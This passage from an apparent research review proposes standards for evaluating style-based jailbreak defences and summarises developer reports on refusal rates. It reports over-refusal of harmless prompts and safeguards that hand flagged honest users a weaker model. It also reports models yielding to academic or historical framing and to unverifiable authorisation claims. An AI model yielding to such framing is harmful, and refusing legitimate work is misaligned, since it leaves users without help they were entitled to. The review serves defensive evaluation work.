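Researchers should also compare defences at the same false alarm rate, measured separately for each style, since almost any detector will catch more attacks if it flags more text. Reporting the attack success rate after one, ten and 100 tries would be most informative, because it would show both how well a typical rewrite works and how much repeated attempts help an attacker. The people who check whether rewrites keep their original meaning shouldn't know which ones succeeded, because this could influence their decisions.

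Evaluators should state the attacker's budget in hours and queries, and should use human attackers as well as automated attacks. In Nasr and colleagues' comparison, the human attackers as a group succeeded in every scenario, including those where an automated search failed.

No published test of a style defence seems to meet all six conditions. FrameShield was not tested on any type of framing held out from its training, the test of style neutralisation reported no results for harmless prompts in the same tones, and Anthropic did not break down its published results by style.

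### What developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model released with two levels of safeguards, and reports the company's tests of it. The test prompts covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without any standing instructions, the model refused none of the harmless prompts and responded safely to 94.7% of the harmful ones. With the instructions used on Anthropic's chat site, it responded safely to 99.5% of the harmful prompts but refused 0.34% of the harmless ones. The published rates combine the languages, and even separate results for people writing in their own language wouldn't show how the model treats English written as a second language.

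Those refusal rates are for the model without the extra classifiers that Anthropic runs in its products. The rates also depend on the prompts. The same card gives Opus 5 a refusal rate of 0.09% without standing instructions, while Jordan measured 6.2% on the hard OR-Bench prompts.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 seemed somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. For example, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user called the request an academic or historical exercise. It also accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't report how often academic or historical framing had this effect.

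An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan held conversations with Fable 5.1 about 100 harmful and 100 dual-use cybersecurity questions (ones with both harmful and legitimate uses). It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. This is encouraging, but the result covers one field and doesn't show how often the attacker tried changing its style.

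Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards use a probe followed by a guard model. Anthropic expects significantly fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Opus 5 has. It says it chose a wide safety margin because the model is so capable. The card's text doesn't give an overall false alarm rate. On most interfaces, flagged requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so an honest user who is flagged gets a weaker model's answer instead of a refusal.

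Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports Anthropic's early estimate that Fable 5's safeguards switched fewer than 5% of sessions to another model. That figure includes any justified switches. The disruption could be much greater for scientists. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% in independent tests affected by its safeguards. The first version of Anthropic's guards had also done badly on this sort of question.

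Stricter training can also make a model refuse legitimate requests. On cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate ones more often.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on OpenAI's offline tests and internal and external attempts to break it. In a separate post, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tests. That is a large improvement, but the figure isn't broken down by style, and without a matching refusal rate for harmless security questions, readers can't tell how much of the gain came from refusing more requests of every kind.
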